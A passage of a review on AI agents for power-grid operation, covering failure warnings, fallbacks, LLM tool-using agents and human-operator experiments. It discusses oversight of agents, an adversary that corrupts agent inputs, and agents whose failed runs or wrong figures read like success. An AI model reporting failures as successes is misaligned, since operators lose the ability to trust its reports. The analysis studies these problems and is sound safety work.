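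*GridAnchor* (2026) applies a related test to the claims that specialised agents make in distribution grids. If *k* of the *n* held-out normal cases look at least as strange as the new claim, the claim gets a *p-value* of (k + 1)/(n + 1). A standard procedure then flags claims so that the expected share of false warnings among the flagged claims stays below a chosen limit. Such a limit would help control rooms, because even an accurate detector of rare failures can otherwise give twenty false warnings for each true one.

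However, the test can miss a lone failure unless it has a lot of data. Suppose a designer applied the procedure to a week of 2,016 steps at once and allowed 10% of the flags to be false. If only one step were abnormal, its p-value would have to be at most 0.1/2,016 for the procedure to flag it. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out normal cases, so the designer would need at least 20,159 of them, or about ten weeks of data. With fewer, the procedure could never flag that step, however abnormal it was.

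### Three seconds to propose, minutes to approve

Confidence estimates matter less if a person examines every action before it is carried out. Fuxjäger and colleagues adapted the AlphaZero agent to recommend actions for an operator to approve. When a monitor predicts that a line will exceed its thermal limit, it starts the agent's search, which produces a ranked list of actions or short sequences of actions. The screen shows how much each would relieve the overload, and the program can also check whether the grid would be N-1 secure afterwards. The operator can test an option in a power-flow simulation, and an action reaches the grid only after the operator confirms it. The monitor then continues from the new state.

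The list appears in under three seconds, which leaves the operator almost all of the time available for a remedy. Fuxjäger and colleagues put that time at between a few minutes and several hours. If a line has already failed and another is overloaded, the operator may have ten minutes, enough to test two or three options by hand.

The ranking depends on a forecast, so the researchers tested the effect of forecast errors. The agent planned its switching for the expected wind, and the researchers then replayed the plans with 10% less wind, 10% more wind, and a 25% shift between the eastern and western halves of the grid in each direction. More than three quarters of the actions still left the grid less congested than doing nothing. A small share made congestion much worse, with overloads the researchers call "potentially disastrous".

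An operator who sees only the result for the expected wind can't tell the reliable options from the fragile ones. The researchers suggest adding a robustness check of this kind to the tool. If the screen showed that one option worked in all five versions of the evening and another in only two, the operator would have an easy-to-understand confidence figure.

The same agent can also prepare plans a day ahead, which gives the operator hours to compare them. One setting controls the balance between switching and changing generation. On 246 simulated days with congestion, plans with an even balance left 0.4% of the overload that would have occurred without action, while plans that used only switching left 5.2%. The evenly balanced plans needed about a fifth of the generation changes that plans without switching did.

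All these results concern control, and no operator took part in the tests. Fuxjäger and colleagues also don't describe what the screen should show when every option is poor. A ranked list always has a top option, which an operator in a hurry could mistake for a recommendation. The tool would therefore still need to warn the operator when the search finds nothing good.

### A fallback that acts in a tenth of a second

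Some problems leave no time for an operator to choose from a list of actions. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) tested automatic checks and fallbacks on a 14-substation grid. They trained a neural network to imitate two rule-based agents and then used those agents as its fallback.

One is a greedy agent, which here picks the action with the lowest maximum line loading. The other, the N-1 agent, also simulates the loss of each line *l* on a list after each action *a*, and calculates

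ρᴺ⁻¹(a) = the highest line loading after action a and the loss of any one listed line.

The agent chooses the action with the smallest ρᴺ⁻¹ from those that cause no overload now. If no such action exists, or if every option would lead to a collapse after some line failure, it behaves like the greedy agent. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) found in an earlier comparison, *Managing power grids through topology actions*, that a similar N-1 rule, combined with a return to the normal layout in calm periods, improved a rule-based agent's performance by 27%.

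In the combined design, a program simulates the network's proposal before carrying it out. If the proposal would raise the maximum loading and leave it above 1, the program cancels it and does nothing. If a line is already overloaded, the fallback agent takes over. In the hardest test, an opponent disconnected a random line twice a day for four hours each time.

| Controller | Days completed | Average time per decision |
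|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 86.3% | 0.0006 seconds |
| Network with check | 89.6% | 0.01 seconds |
| Network with check and greedy fallback | 93.8% | 0.03 seconds |
| Network with check and N-1 fallback | 95.2% | 0.09 seconds |
| Greedy agent alone | 81.8% | 0.7 seconds |
| N-1 agent alone | 92.4% | 4.7 seconds |

The check and the N-1 fallback together cut the share of failed days from 13.7% to 4.8%. (The N-1 agent isn't designed to work with a line already out, so the greedy agent stood in for it during outages.)

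The greedy agent completed fewer days than the network it backed up, but adding it raised the network's result by several points. A fallback only has to be better than the main controller in the situations it takes over. The rule for deferring to a person has the same condition.

These fallback agents are simple and easy to inspect, but nobody has proved that they keep the grid safe. The greedy agent failed to keep the grid running on 18% of the days when it worked alone. Zhang's design uses a more cautious fallback. When disagreement among the networks passes a threshold, an optimisation program takes over and calculates settings that keep voltage and line loading within their limits. How well it does this depends on how accurate its model of the grid is.

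De Jong and colleagues measured days completed and computing time, and their design sends no message to an operator. A takeover within a tenth of a second is too fast for a person to approve. The operator has time to think only after the fallback has relieved the overload and before the next problem. Approval is the better choice when the operator has ten minutes to decide, but a problem that must be handled in ten seconds calls for a fallback. A control room could use both, with the fallback acting if nobody answers a request for approval in time. The fallback should still report each takeover so that operators know how often the main agent needs it.

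How cautious a fallback can be depends on what happens when it takes over. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a program that predicts how leaked hydrogen spreads but doesn't control anything. The paper advises operators to trigger a safety barrier when a prediction is very uncertain, and keeps an independent emergency shutdown system as the last layer. A plant that shuts down unnecessarily loses production but stays safe, whereas a grid can't shut down safely, so its fallbacks have to come in stages. *Assured autonomy* (2025) lists cautious changes in generation, then automatic protection, and controlled disconnection of customers as the last resort.

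### AI4REALNET

Much of this work comes from one European project, AI4REALNET, which began in October 2023 and is due to end in March 2027. It has a budget of about €4 million, and its partners include RTE and TenneT, the Dutch-German grid operator. The project helped fund the failure predictor and the fallback experiments.

The AI4REALNET project uses three open simulators: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for rail networks, and BlueSky for air traffic. It considers three levels of automation. At the first, people keep full control and the AI advises them. At the second, people and the AI learn from each other. At the third, the AI controls the system under human supervision. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, lists 12 test scenarios and 62 measures. These cover both the software, such as how well it withstands faults and attacks, and its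 users, such as their workload and trust in the system.

The most detailed robustness results are for power grids. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) falsified what an agent observed without changing the simulated grid. They averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 28 days on the 14-substation grid.

The mildest test simulated faulty meters. At each step, there was a 20% chance of a new fault, which lasted half an hour on average, so about one reading was wrong at any moment. The agent survived for about 95% as many steps as it did with correct data. A second program adjusted all the readings at every step, by at most 10%, to make the agent's best action look worse. This changed fewer than two decisions in 1,000, and the agent survived for more than 90% of its normal time.

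A third program learned when to interfere and which readings to change. It made the agent depart from the decisions it would have made with correct data in only 53 cases per 1,000, yet survival fell below 30%. The share of unchanged decisions is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a few wrong decisions at the worst moments can make the grid fail.

Tjhay and colleagues also measured how long the agent took to recover. With faulty meters, its reward typically fell for 36 to 40 hours before reaching its lowest point, then took another 33 to 44 hours to recover. The agent had no way to warn anyone, and the study did not measure warnings. A confidence estimate might not have helped, since it would have used the same false readings.

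The results for rail and air traffic are less concrete so far. CORDIS describes learned agents for railways, a tool for dividing airspace into sectors with an operator's help, and work on conformal prediction and other uncertainty estimates, but gives no figures for any of this. The project's measures therefore can't yet be used to compare how well rail or air traffic agents and grid agents warn of their failures.

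The project has started to put the power-grid parts together. Bessa's *AINETUS* presents a platform that combines Grid2Op, several learned agents, an operator screen and alarm functions, including failure prediction and uncertainty estimates. The plan was to install it at RTE in April 2026. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that uncertainty estimates and an agent's awareness of its own limits still need development before people and AI can work together smoothly.

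### Failures the simulator does not contain

A simulator can produce 40,000 failures, which no real grid could do, and it lets researchers test every method under the same conditions. But it produces only the failures built into it. The opponent disconnects lines from a fixed list, and De Jong and colleagues limited that list to six of the grid's 20 lines, matching the outages in the training data. They had already found that the greedy agent failed almost every day when certain lines not on the list were out. The 95.2% was therefore measured on a grid where the worst line failures never happen.

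On real grids, a circuit breaker can also fail to open, protection equipment can disconnect the wrong line, or a storm can take out three lines in ten minutes. The control room can lose part of its data at the same time. De Jong and colleagues add that real grids are larger, contain more types of equipment and change frequently, so an agent would have to cope with networks it wasn't trained on.

The simulator also makes the agent's own checks look more reliable than they would be in practice. The agent normally tests an action with the same equations and line data as the simulated grid that carries it out, so only the forecasts can be wrong. On a real grid, a line's thermal limit in the database might be out of date, or a switch that the model shows as closed might be open. The check would then approve a harmful action, and the search, the failure predictor and the fallback could all make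 the same mistake because they share that data.

Running more simulations doesn't reveal how an agent handles faults that the simulator leaves out. If an agent gets through 3,000 independent simulated weeks without losing the grid, its failure rate on such weeks is very likely below one in 1,000. But if a real grid has an unmodelled fault once every 200 weeks, and the agent neither handles it nor warns of it, the true failure rate is at least five times that limit. Another 30,000 simulated weeks without a failure would lower the limit but wouldn't change the failure rate on the real grid.

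Researchers can test how well a warning method handles unexpected failures by leaving a whole type of failure out of its training. For example, a failure predictor could be trained on overloads and single line losses, then tested on double line losses or a substation fault. If it still warned of most failures, there would be some reason to hope it could detect a fault nobody had thought of. Lehna and colleagues gave their failure predictor an easier test, using separate scenarios that were new weeks on a familiar grid.

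## Language-model agents tested on grid operation tasks

The agents in the competitions and simulation studies choose from a fixed list of actions. Researchers have also begun to build grid agents around large language models, the programs behind chatbots. An engineer types a request in ordinary language, for example to calculate and plot the voltages on a local network at nine in the morning. The model then calls software *tools* one at a time, using each output to choose the next, until it can write a reply. These tools include power-flow solvers, which calculate voltages and currents across a grid, and optimisation programs, which search for the cheapest generator settings within the grid's limits.

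Most of the agents below run studies on a computer model of a grid and are not connected to a real one. Their tests mainly show whether they give engineers a correct analysis. An operator who acted on that analysis would still need to know when it was wrong.

### Confidence without a value function

Many trained controllers estimate the future reward of an action, and a designer can turn that estimate into a warning. A language model calculates the probability of the next fragment of text. A high probability means the fragment fits the preceding text, but a voltage given in it can still be wrong.

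In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to add up three electrical loads. It correctly gave 900 watts of active power, which does useful work, and 913.2 volt-amperes of apparent power, the total the wires have to carry. For reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work, it gave 100 units. The correct value, calculated from the other two, is √(913.2² − 900²) ≈ 154.7. The reply did not indicate that its figure for reactive power might be wrong.

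An operator could ask the model for a confidence estimate, but that estimate is also text generated by the model, and someone would have to check its calibration like that of any other confidence figure. The operator could also put the same question to a model several times, or to several models, and see whether the answers agree.

A comparison by Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) shows the difficulty, although they didn't intend it as a test of confidence. They ran their agent, GridMind, with six language models to find the five most harmful line losses on the 118-substation test grid. Five models listed the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini listed four of those lines and one other, and reported 165%.

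A majority vote would reject GPT-5 Mini's answer. But if all six models used the solver the same way, the 165% figure must come from the line that only GPT-5 Mini listed, and the majority missed the worst case. Jin and colleagues mention this possibility but don't confirm it or rule it out.

### How PowerDAG checks each step

Language models also call tools in the wrong order, and the tools often return no error. For example, a solver can run on an outdated version of the network and report success. *PowerDAG* (Badmus and Pandey, 2026) describes an agent that automates studies of distribution networks and is designed to catch such mistakes before anything changes.

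PowerDAG starts with an archive of 50 solved requests, each with an expert-verified sequence of tool calls. It picks the requests worded most like the new one, about 14 on average, and the language model drops those whose steps don't fit. The rest go into the prompt as worked examples. The model then proposes its first tool call.

Before a tool call runs, a supervisor program that contains no language model checks it against a library of 112 rules. Each rule lists the tools that must have run beforehand, and the call goes ahead only if all of them have. For example, if the model tries to check for voltage violations before solving the power flow, the supervisor blocks the check, leaves the simulated network unchanged, and sends the model a message to call the missing tool first. The model then continues from there.

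Badmus and Pandey derived the rules from patterns in the expert sequences, and a specialist compared them with the tools' documentation. The rules cover 94 of the 108 tools, and the other 14 run unchecked.

The published rule has another gap, because E records only that a tool has run at some point. If the model solves the power flow, changes a load, and then checks the voltages without solving again, the solver is still in E, so the supervisor would apparently let the check read outdated voltages. An audit of 1,034 valid calls and 1,393 constructed violations found no mistakes by the supervisor, but it tested whether the software applied its rules correctly, so it would not reveal a missing rule.

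### Results with and without the supervisor

The test set has 150 requests about four real local power networks in Vermont. The requests cover ten kinds of study, from looking up equipment to placing car chargers, and each needs between 2 and 21 tool calls. Badmus and Pandey ran each request once with each of ten language models. A run succeeded if it contained all the expert's tool calls, with compatible settings and in a valid order, and made no extra changes to the network.

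| Language model | Full PowerDAG | Without supervisor | Without worked examples | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 89.3% | 66.0% | 68.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 12.7% | 9.3% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Average of all ten | 74.9% | 63.6% | 64.1% | 40.9% |

With GPT-5.5, removing the supervisor raised the number of failed requests from 3 to 11. The mid-sized Gemma model lost 23 percentage points, the largest drop among the ten models. The smallest model failed most of the time in every version because it could not follow the supervisor's corrections.

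Three failures in 150 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.4% to 6%. The test requests also belong to the same ten kinds of study as those in the archive, so the result measures how well the agent adapts a known procedure. The agent could do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

The paper reports that only 8 of the 1,178 runs in which the supervisor intervened (0.7%) "fail afterward", but this figure probably counts only cases in which the model ignored the supervisor's advice. The success rates imply that 376 of PowerDAG's 1,500 runs failed. The supervisor did not intervene in 322 of the 1,500, so at least 54 of the failed runs included an intervention.

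The supervisor blocked between six and seven calls per run on average. Its messages go to the language model, so the engineer sees only the final reply. The number of blocked calls might be an easily collected warning signal, because a study that needed 15 corrections is probably less reliable than one that needed none. The published figures don't show whether this count predicts failure.

### A test that never rewards stopping

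Every request in PowerDAG's test set has a correct answer, and declining a request scores the same as answering it incorrectly. This is equivalent to setting q, the operator's chance of failing, to 1 in the cost rule for deferral. An agent tuned to score well on such a test should therefore always attempt the task.

Rojas and colleagues propose a measure that would reward stopping. Their *safe-failure rate* is

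Pr(the agent withholds its numbers and reports the failure | the result fails verification).

One of their own agents, GridDebugAgent, tried to repair 39 cases in which losing a piece of equipment had pushed a grid outside its limits, and it fully repaired 17. If, as a made-up example, it admitted the problem in 20 of the other 22, its safe-failure rate (the share of failures it admits) would be 91%, and in two cases the operator would wrongly believe that the grid was safe. A test would also have to count needless refusals, because an agent that declined every task would never report a wrong number.

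Rojas and colleagues knew of no earlier framework that combined these measures for grid agents. The published results for PowerDAG, GridMind and Grid-Agent, another system of this kind, contain no abstention rate. For AgentiGrid, a research platform for grid planning, *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) lists different quantities to measure next: the number of iterations, the time and the amount of text processed.

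Abstention is harder to test in better models because they fail less often. GPT-5.5 failed three requests, too few to estimate how often it would report a failure. A useful test set would need requests that should fail, such as a study of a network missing from the database or one based on contradictory meter readings.

It would also need repeated runs. Rojas and colleagues recommend counting the tasks that an agent completes on every one of several attempts. An agent with an independent 2% chance of failing each attempt would complete about 90% of tasks five times out of five. If it instead always failed the same three tasks in 150 and completed the rest, that share would be 98%. Repeating a task could expose the random failures but not the systematic ones.

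### When the agents retry, ask or give up

GridMind checks each solution the solver returns. If a solution fails the check, the agent can adjust the solver's tolerances, switch to another algorithm, or ask the user for clarification. Jin and colleagues don't report how often it does each. Asking is safest when the request was ambiguous, while loosening a tolerance could let a poor solution pass.

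*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is closer to a controller. It is designed to fix overloads, voltage violations and disconnected areas by switching lines, using batteries and, as a last resort, cutting consumption. One part plans a series of actions and another carries them out on a copy of the grid. A validator then looks for remaining or new violations. If the plan made no improvement, the agent undoes it and tries again.

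Grid-Agent fixed every scenario with four of the six language models tested, but only 63% and 44% of scenarios with the two smallest. The model with the 44% result rarely cut consumption, even though some scenarios may have required it.

Grid-Agent stops when no violations remain or when it reaches a maximum number of attempts. In the paper's algorithm, the agent then writes an explanation and returns the network in either case, so a failed run could look much like a success to the operator. A warning would be easy to add because the validator already detects remaining violations, but the paper describes no handover to the operator.

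| System | When software checks the work | After a failed check | What reaches the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerDAG | Before each tool call | The model receives a correction and continues | The final reply |
| GridMind | After each solution | The agent retries or asks for clarification | A reply or a question |
| Grid-Agent | Before each action and after each plan, on a copy of the grid | The agent undoes the plan and makes another | A summary |

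X-GridAgent runs multi-step studies across several power-system simulators. According to Badmus and Pandey, X-GridAgent, GridMind and Grid-Agent do not explicitly enforce the order of tool calls. A separate system, Grid-Mind, studies new connections to the grid and compares its replies with the tools' results to catch invented numbers. *Grid-Mind* (2026) reports that the system passed 49 of 56 self-correction tests.

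### Blocked calls, doubts and decisions

Rule checks, validation and human oversight do different jobs, though papers on these systems often present them together as safety features. PowerDAG's supervisor, for example, blocks a call if a required tool hasn't run, regardless of the model's confidence. It allows any call that breaks no rule, even if the model has misunderstood the request.

An instruction in the prompt is weaker than such a rule because a model can fail to follow it. GridMind's prompt tells the model never to fabricate solver results, but *Assured autonomy* points out that prompts are not enforceable constraints.

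An agent recognises uncertainty when it notices a reason to doubt its own result, as happened in one GridMind log. Jin and colleagues asked the agent to solve the 118-substation grid, and the solver reported success. But the agent pointed out that the generators were producing 3,868.4 megawatts while consumers were using 4,242, a shortfall of 373.6 megawatts that is impossible in a valid solution. It listed possible causes and recommended checking how the software had scaled the consumption.

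The language model caught this imbalance after the software checks had missed it. GridMind's stated tolerance for imbalance is 0.0001 per unit, or 0.01 megawatts on the usual base of 100. Jin and colleagues report a 100% success rate for every model on this grid, so their measure of success probably doesn't count such an imbalance as a failure. One log isn't enough to establish how often the agent would notice a problem of this kind.

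The operator gets a decision to make only if the agent stops before taking an action with real consequences, not when a tool call is blocked or the agent states a doubt. Rojas and colleagues distinguish tools that only read or calculate from tools that change something outside the agent, such as a generator's output, and recommend safeguards such as human approval for the second kind. Limiting approval to those tools keeps the number of approvals manageable. The expert solutions in PowerDAG's test set contain 1,330 tool calls, about nine per request, which is too many to approve one by one.

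Developers of AI agents rarely document where such stops occur. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents on agents in general. Forty made clear how the agent used its tools, but only six made clear at which points somebody could intervene, and only four made clear whether the validator was independent of the agent. The audit covers only what developers publish, so some systems may have better controls than their documents show. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also lists inadequate human oversight as a recurring gap in power systems and the three other fields it surveys.

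### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

The best argument for language-model agents is that an operator can question them. An alarm in the 2021 competition gave only a region and a time, and the operator had to work out the rest. The GridMind reply gave the size of the imbalance, possible causes and a suggested next step. An operator could then ask what would happen if another generator started.

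Such answers can be accurate when a solver produces the numbers. Rojas and colleagues tested an agent called EVAgent on 20 days of data from a car-charging site, with five runs per day and two language models. It reproduced the solver's results every time. Without the solver, the same models left 7.5 and 9.5 times as much energy undelivered. EVAgent also asks the user for required details missing from a request. This is useful, though a missing detail is much easier to detect than a wrong assumption.

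EVAgent took about 30 seconds per request, and GridMind took 25 to 93 seconds to search for harmful line losses. At those speeds, an operator with ten minutes to deal with an overload could get an answer and still have time to check it.

The argument against these agents is that a wrong explanation can read as well as a right one. The GridMind reply that pointed out the imbalance also described the grid as lightly loaded, because no line was above 3.97% of its limit. On the same test grid, GridMind's other analysis found an overload of at least 137% after the loss of a single line. One outage could hardly cause such a jump, so the two analyses probably used different line limits. The 3.97% figure was therefore probably meaningless, although "lightly loaded" was a sensible description of it.

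An operator under pressure may accept the explanation anyway. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Buçinca and colleagues suggesting that people accept an AI's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that the explanation, the validation and the confidence statement may all come from the system that acted, so all three can repeat the same mistake.

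Al-Refai and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations that only justify a result afterwards from those with evidence a person can test. The operator can confirm the missing 373.6 megawatts with one subtraction, but would have to look up the line limits to find the fault in "lightly loaded", and the reply gives no reason to do so.

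## Experiments with human operators: how people respond to warnings and handovers

The L2RPN competitions scored warnings as if an operator could act usefully on them, although no operator took part. A warned operator's ability to rescue the grid depends on what they have been doing for the past few hours and, over the years, on how often they still solve such problems themselves.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Marot and colleagues point out that it uses power grids as an introductory example. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest, including the hardest cases, to the operator. The operator also gets less practice, because the machine now does the routine work that used to provide it.

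In the earlier example, the agent copes with 95 of 100 difficult winter evenings. If five operators share the shifts, each used to handle 20 such evenings a year. With the agent in charge, each handles one, and it is one the agent couldn't cope with. Less practice and harder evenings both raise *q*, the operator's chance of failing, so a designer who measured *q* before installing the agent would underestimate it.

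Marot and colleagues fear the same effect at RTE, where operators know their part of the grid in depth. If a persuasive assistant led operators to rely on it too heavily, they could gradually lose that knowledge and discover the loss only when the assistant failed. Learning a different system can take an operator months, so no warning could come early enough for operators to relearn what they had lost.

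### Performance when the automation fails

The best-known attempt to measure these effects is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranks systems by their *degree of automation*, which is higher if a system does more of the work at a given stage or takes over later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

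With more automation, people and machines together performed better in routine conditions, and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had worked with more of it performed worse and were less aware of the situation. These losses were most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem because the person has stopped taking part in the decisions and must suddenly rejoin them.

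A warning alone falls on the safer side of that boundary, because it informs the operator and leaves the choice open. But the agents in the 2021 competition also chose and carried out every action, so an operator supervising one would have worked with a very high degree of automation all day, even with an alarm 35 minutes before a failure.

The meta-analysis gives only a rough measure of the losses. It ranks conditions by whether the differences between them were statistically significant, so it can miss a large effect in a small experiment and fully count a small effect in a large one. Jamieson and Skraaning, who looked separately at the findings from complex work settings, doubt that the ranking method can support conclusions about performance, workload or awareness. Their rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, but an experiment with three degrees of automation has only six possible orders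 of results, ignoring ties, so a perfect −1 would occur by chance one time in six.

One remedy is to keep the person involved in part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to do this. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compares full and partial automation of targeting while pilots also steered and monitored the system. Under full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon, while partial automation left the release to the pilot. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation, although they did that task entirely by hand in both conditions.

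The partial condition resembles an approval step. The result suggests that a person who must confirm each action also pays more attention to everything else, which would be a benefit even if the operator approved every proposal. The effect might not carry over to a control room, where the operator could already have confirmed dozens of switching actions that week.

### Acting on a warning and relying on silence

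Operators can trust a warning system in two ways. *Compliance* means acting when a warning comes, and *reliance* means doing other work when none comes. False warnings mainly weaken compliance, because operators learn that most warnings require no action. Missed warnings mainly weaken reliance. After a failure with no warning, operators go back to watching the screens.

A loss of compliance can cancel the advantage of a sensitive detector. Suppose an operator properly checks 90% of warnings if half of them are justified, but only 50% if one in 20 is. A detector that catches 90% of failures, with many false warnings, then leads to a proper check before 45% of failures. A stricter detector that catches only 70%, with few false warnings, leads to one before 63%. (The figures are invented. How steeply compliance falls is exactly what an experiment would have to measure.)

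Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, studied a related question in a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The simulator has 80 possible alarms, some of them irrelevant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and had usable data from 87.

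Every participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to set the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow backup and turn down a pump in the meantime. The third was a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague in the plant was assumed to have fixed it.

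One group worked with the full set of alarms and another with a system that filtered out the less critical ones. In the first two scenarios, which produced few alarms, the filter made little difference. In the alarm flood, the group with the filter made significantly fewer errors (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor stable for longer (p = 0.002). This group also acknowledged more alarms, which may mean that they took them more seriously. But Amazu and colleagues note that acknowledging alarms often can also be a sign that an operator has failed to pick out the critical one.

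The researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups. Seven were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. Not all seven favoured the filter, since in the alarm flood the group without it set the cooling temperature closer to the value in the procedure.

The experiment supports half of the argument about false warnings, since needless alarms did harm when many came at once. It didn't vary the share of false warnings over weeks, the period in which an operator would learn to distrust an agent. It also didn't test missed warnings.

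### AI support in the same plant

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI tool that recommended actions. The paper compares two of the four groups, 25 people who worked with the tool and 23 who worked without it. Both groups had the same alarm filter and on-screen procedures.

The tool looks for readings that contradict each other. If, for example, the automatic control is on but the nitrogen flow is far too low, it searches for a fault that would explain both. It then predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and picks the action with the best expected result, such as setting the flow by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, suggests an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value lies outside the range, the tool discards it and shows the range instead.

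The table shows the average time participants took to make their first move, switching the failed control from automatic to manual. The last column divides the difference between the groups by the typical spread between individuals. Values above 0.8 usually count as large.

| Fault | Without AI support | With AI support | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | 1.7 |
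| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | 2.5 |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | 0.8 (not significant) |

The gains in the first two scenarios are very large, partly because the tool gave its users a head start. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which describes the same set-up, the tool's panel shows the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm goes off. The other group had to notice the fault unaided or wait for the alarm. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the early warning from that of the recommended action. For a grid agent that sends warnings without advice, this is the most important comparison.

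Despite the faster reactions, Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates between the two groups in any scenario. With about 21 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a large change in errors, such as a fall from 50% to 10%. In the nitrogen scenario, the group with AI support did have less serious consequences, such as less air getting into the tank.

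The alarm flood is the scenario most like a grid emergency, and the tool may have done harm there. Mietkiewicz and colleagues list an average "response time" of 788 seconds without the tool and 680 seconds with it, and treat shorter times as better. But Amazu and colleagues explain that the measure in this scenario is survival time, or how long the operator kept the reactor under control, so longer times are better. If both papers use the same measure, operators with the tool lost control almost two minutes earlier on average. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it gives no reason to think the tool helped.

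### Faster but less aware

During each scenario, the researchers interrupted the participants with three questions about the plant's current state, its likely future state and the difficulty of the situation. The group with AI support scored significantly lower overall. After each scenario, the participants rated their own awareness, and these ratings did not differ between the groups. People who had lost track of the plant apparently didn't notice. An operator in that state would have no reason to ask for more information before taking over.

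Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that people came to depend on the tool. Those who worked through the written procedures took longer but understood the plant better. The team concludes that operators should use such a tool when time is short and otherwise follow the ordinary procedures.

They also conclude that the tool lowered workload, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a standard workload questionnaire, the groups did not differ on the overall index and differed on only one of the six scales, frustration, which was lower with AI support (p = 0.02). If the scales were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large on at least one of them about one time in nine.

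Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, looked for physical signs of effort in 41 of these participants. Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly between the groups with and without AI support. Pupils, which widen with mental effort, were 5% to 9% smaller in the group with AI support while a critical alarm was active (p = 0.003). That p-value is too low because the analysis treats about 90 measurements from 41 people as if each came from a different person.

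Smaller pupils suggest less mental effort, which the researchers attributed to the tool making the work easier. But operators would also make less effort if they had stopped thinking about the plant, and the lower awareness scores fit that explanation at least as well.

### Eight grid operators at TenneT

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions in TenneT's control room, under conditions much closer to real grid operation than those in studies of students using a chemical plant simulator. The tool proposes ways to relieve congestion up to 24 hours ahead and leaves every decision to the operator. All eight of its users, who were senior operators, took part.

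Each of the eight operators worked through 11 small tasks with the tool while the researchers recorded whether they needed help. Four needed no help, two asked a question near the end about the drawings that show which switches to move, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. The average score was 90 out of 100, and the operators' trust in AI tools averaged 69.

Three of the operators then used the tool freely on larger tasks. They followed almost exactly the steps the designers had expected, from finding the overloaded hours to comparing remedies. They sometimes skipped the final drawing because they already knew which switches to use. They rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and the workload at zero.

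A workload of zero suggests that the tasks were too easy to show how the tool performs under pressure. The researchers had also picked two of the three participants because they had done especially well in the first round. The study didn't compare the participants with operators who worked without the tool, so it can't show whether the tool led to better decisions.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool never gave poor advice during the test. The operators therefore had no chance to catch a bad proposal, which is the main purpose of requiring their approval. The researchers expect people with little trust and plenty of time to check the AI more carefully, but they leave open what a busier operator would do.

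The study was part of AI4REALNET, a European project that also works on railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which covers the project up to September 2025, mentions test protocols but gives no results from human participants in any of the three fields. Participants in such tests would use an interface that, according to Bessa, shows risk notifications next to suggestions the operator can adopt.

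Air traffic would offer a particularly good comparison. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes an AI system for dividing airspace into sectors, which supervisors now do. The system would either act only with the supervisor's consent or act alone and let the supervisor revise the result. Researchers could directly measure how much awareness the consent step preserves by giving both versions the same hidden fault.

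### How much notice a person needs

The tests at TenneT did not measure how much notice an operator needs, so they can't confirm the 2021 competition's ideal of 35 minutes. The plant experiment provides only weak evidence on this question.

Without AI support, participants in the plant took an average of 339 seconds to set the nitrogen flow correctly in the first scenario and 361 seconds to switch to the backup in the second. A designer also has to allow for slow responses. If the times followed a bell curve, one person in 20 would have needed almost ten minutes in the first scenario and almost nine in the second. These times run from the start of the fault, before any alarm, so people would need somewhat less time after a warning. The competition's minimum of ten minutes is therefore plausible, but it may be too short for an unfamiliar problem, because these faults were simple and participants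 had written instructions.

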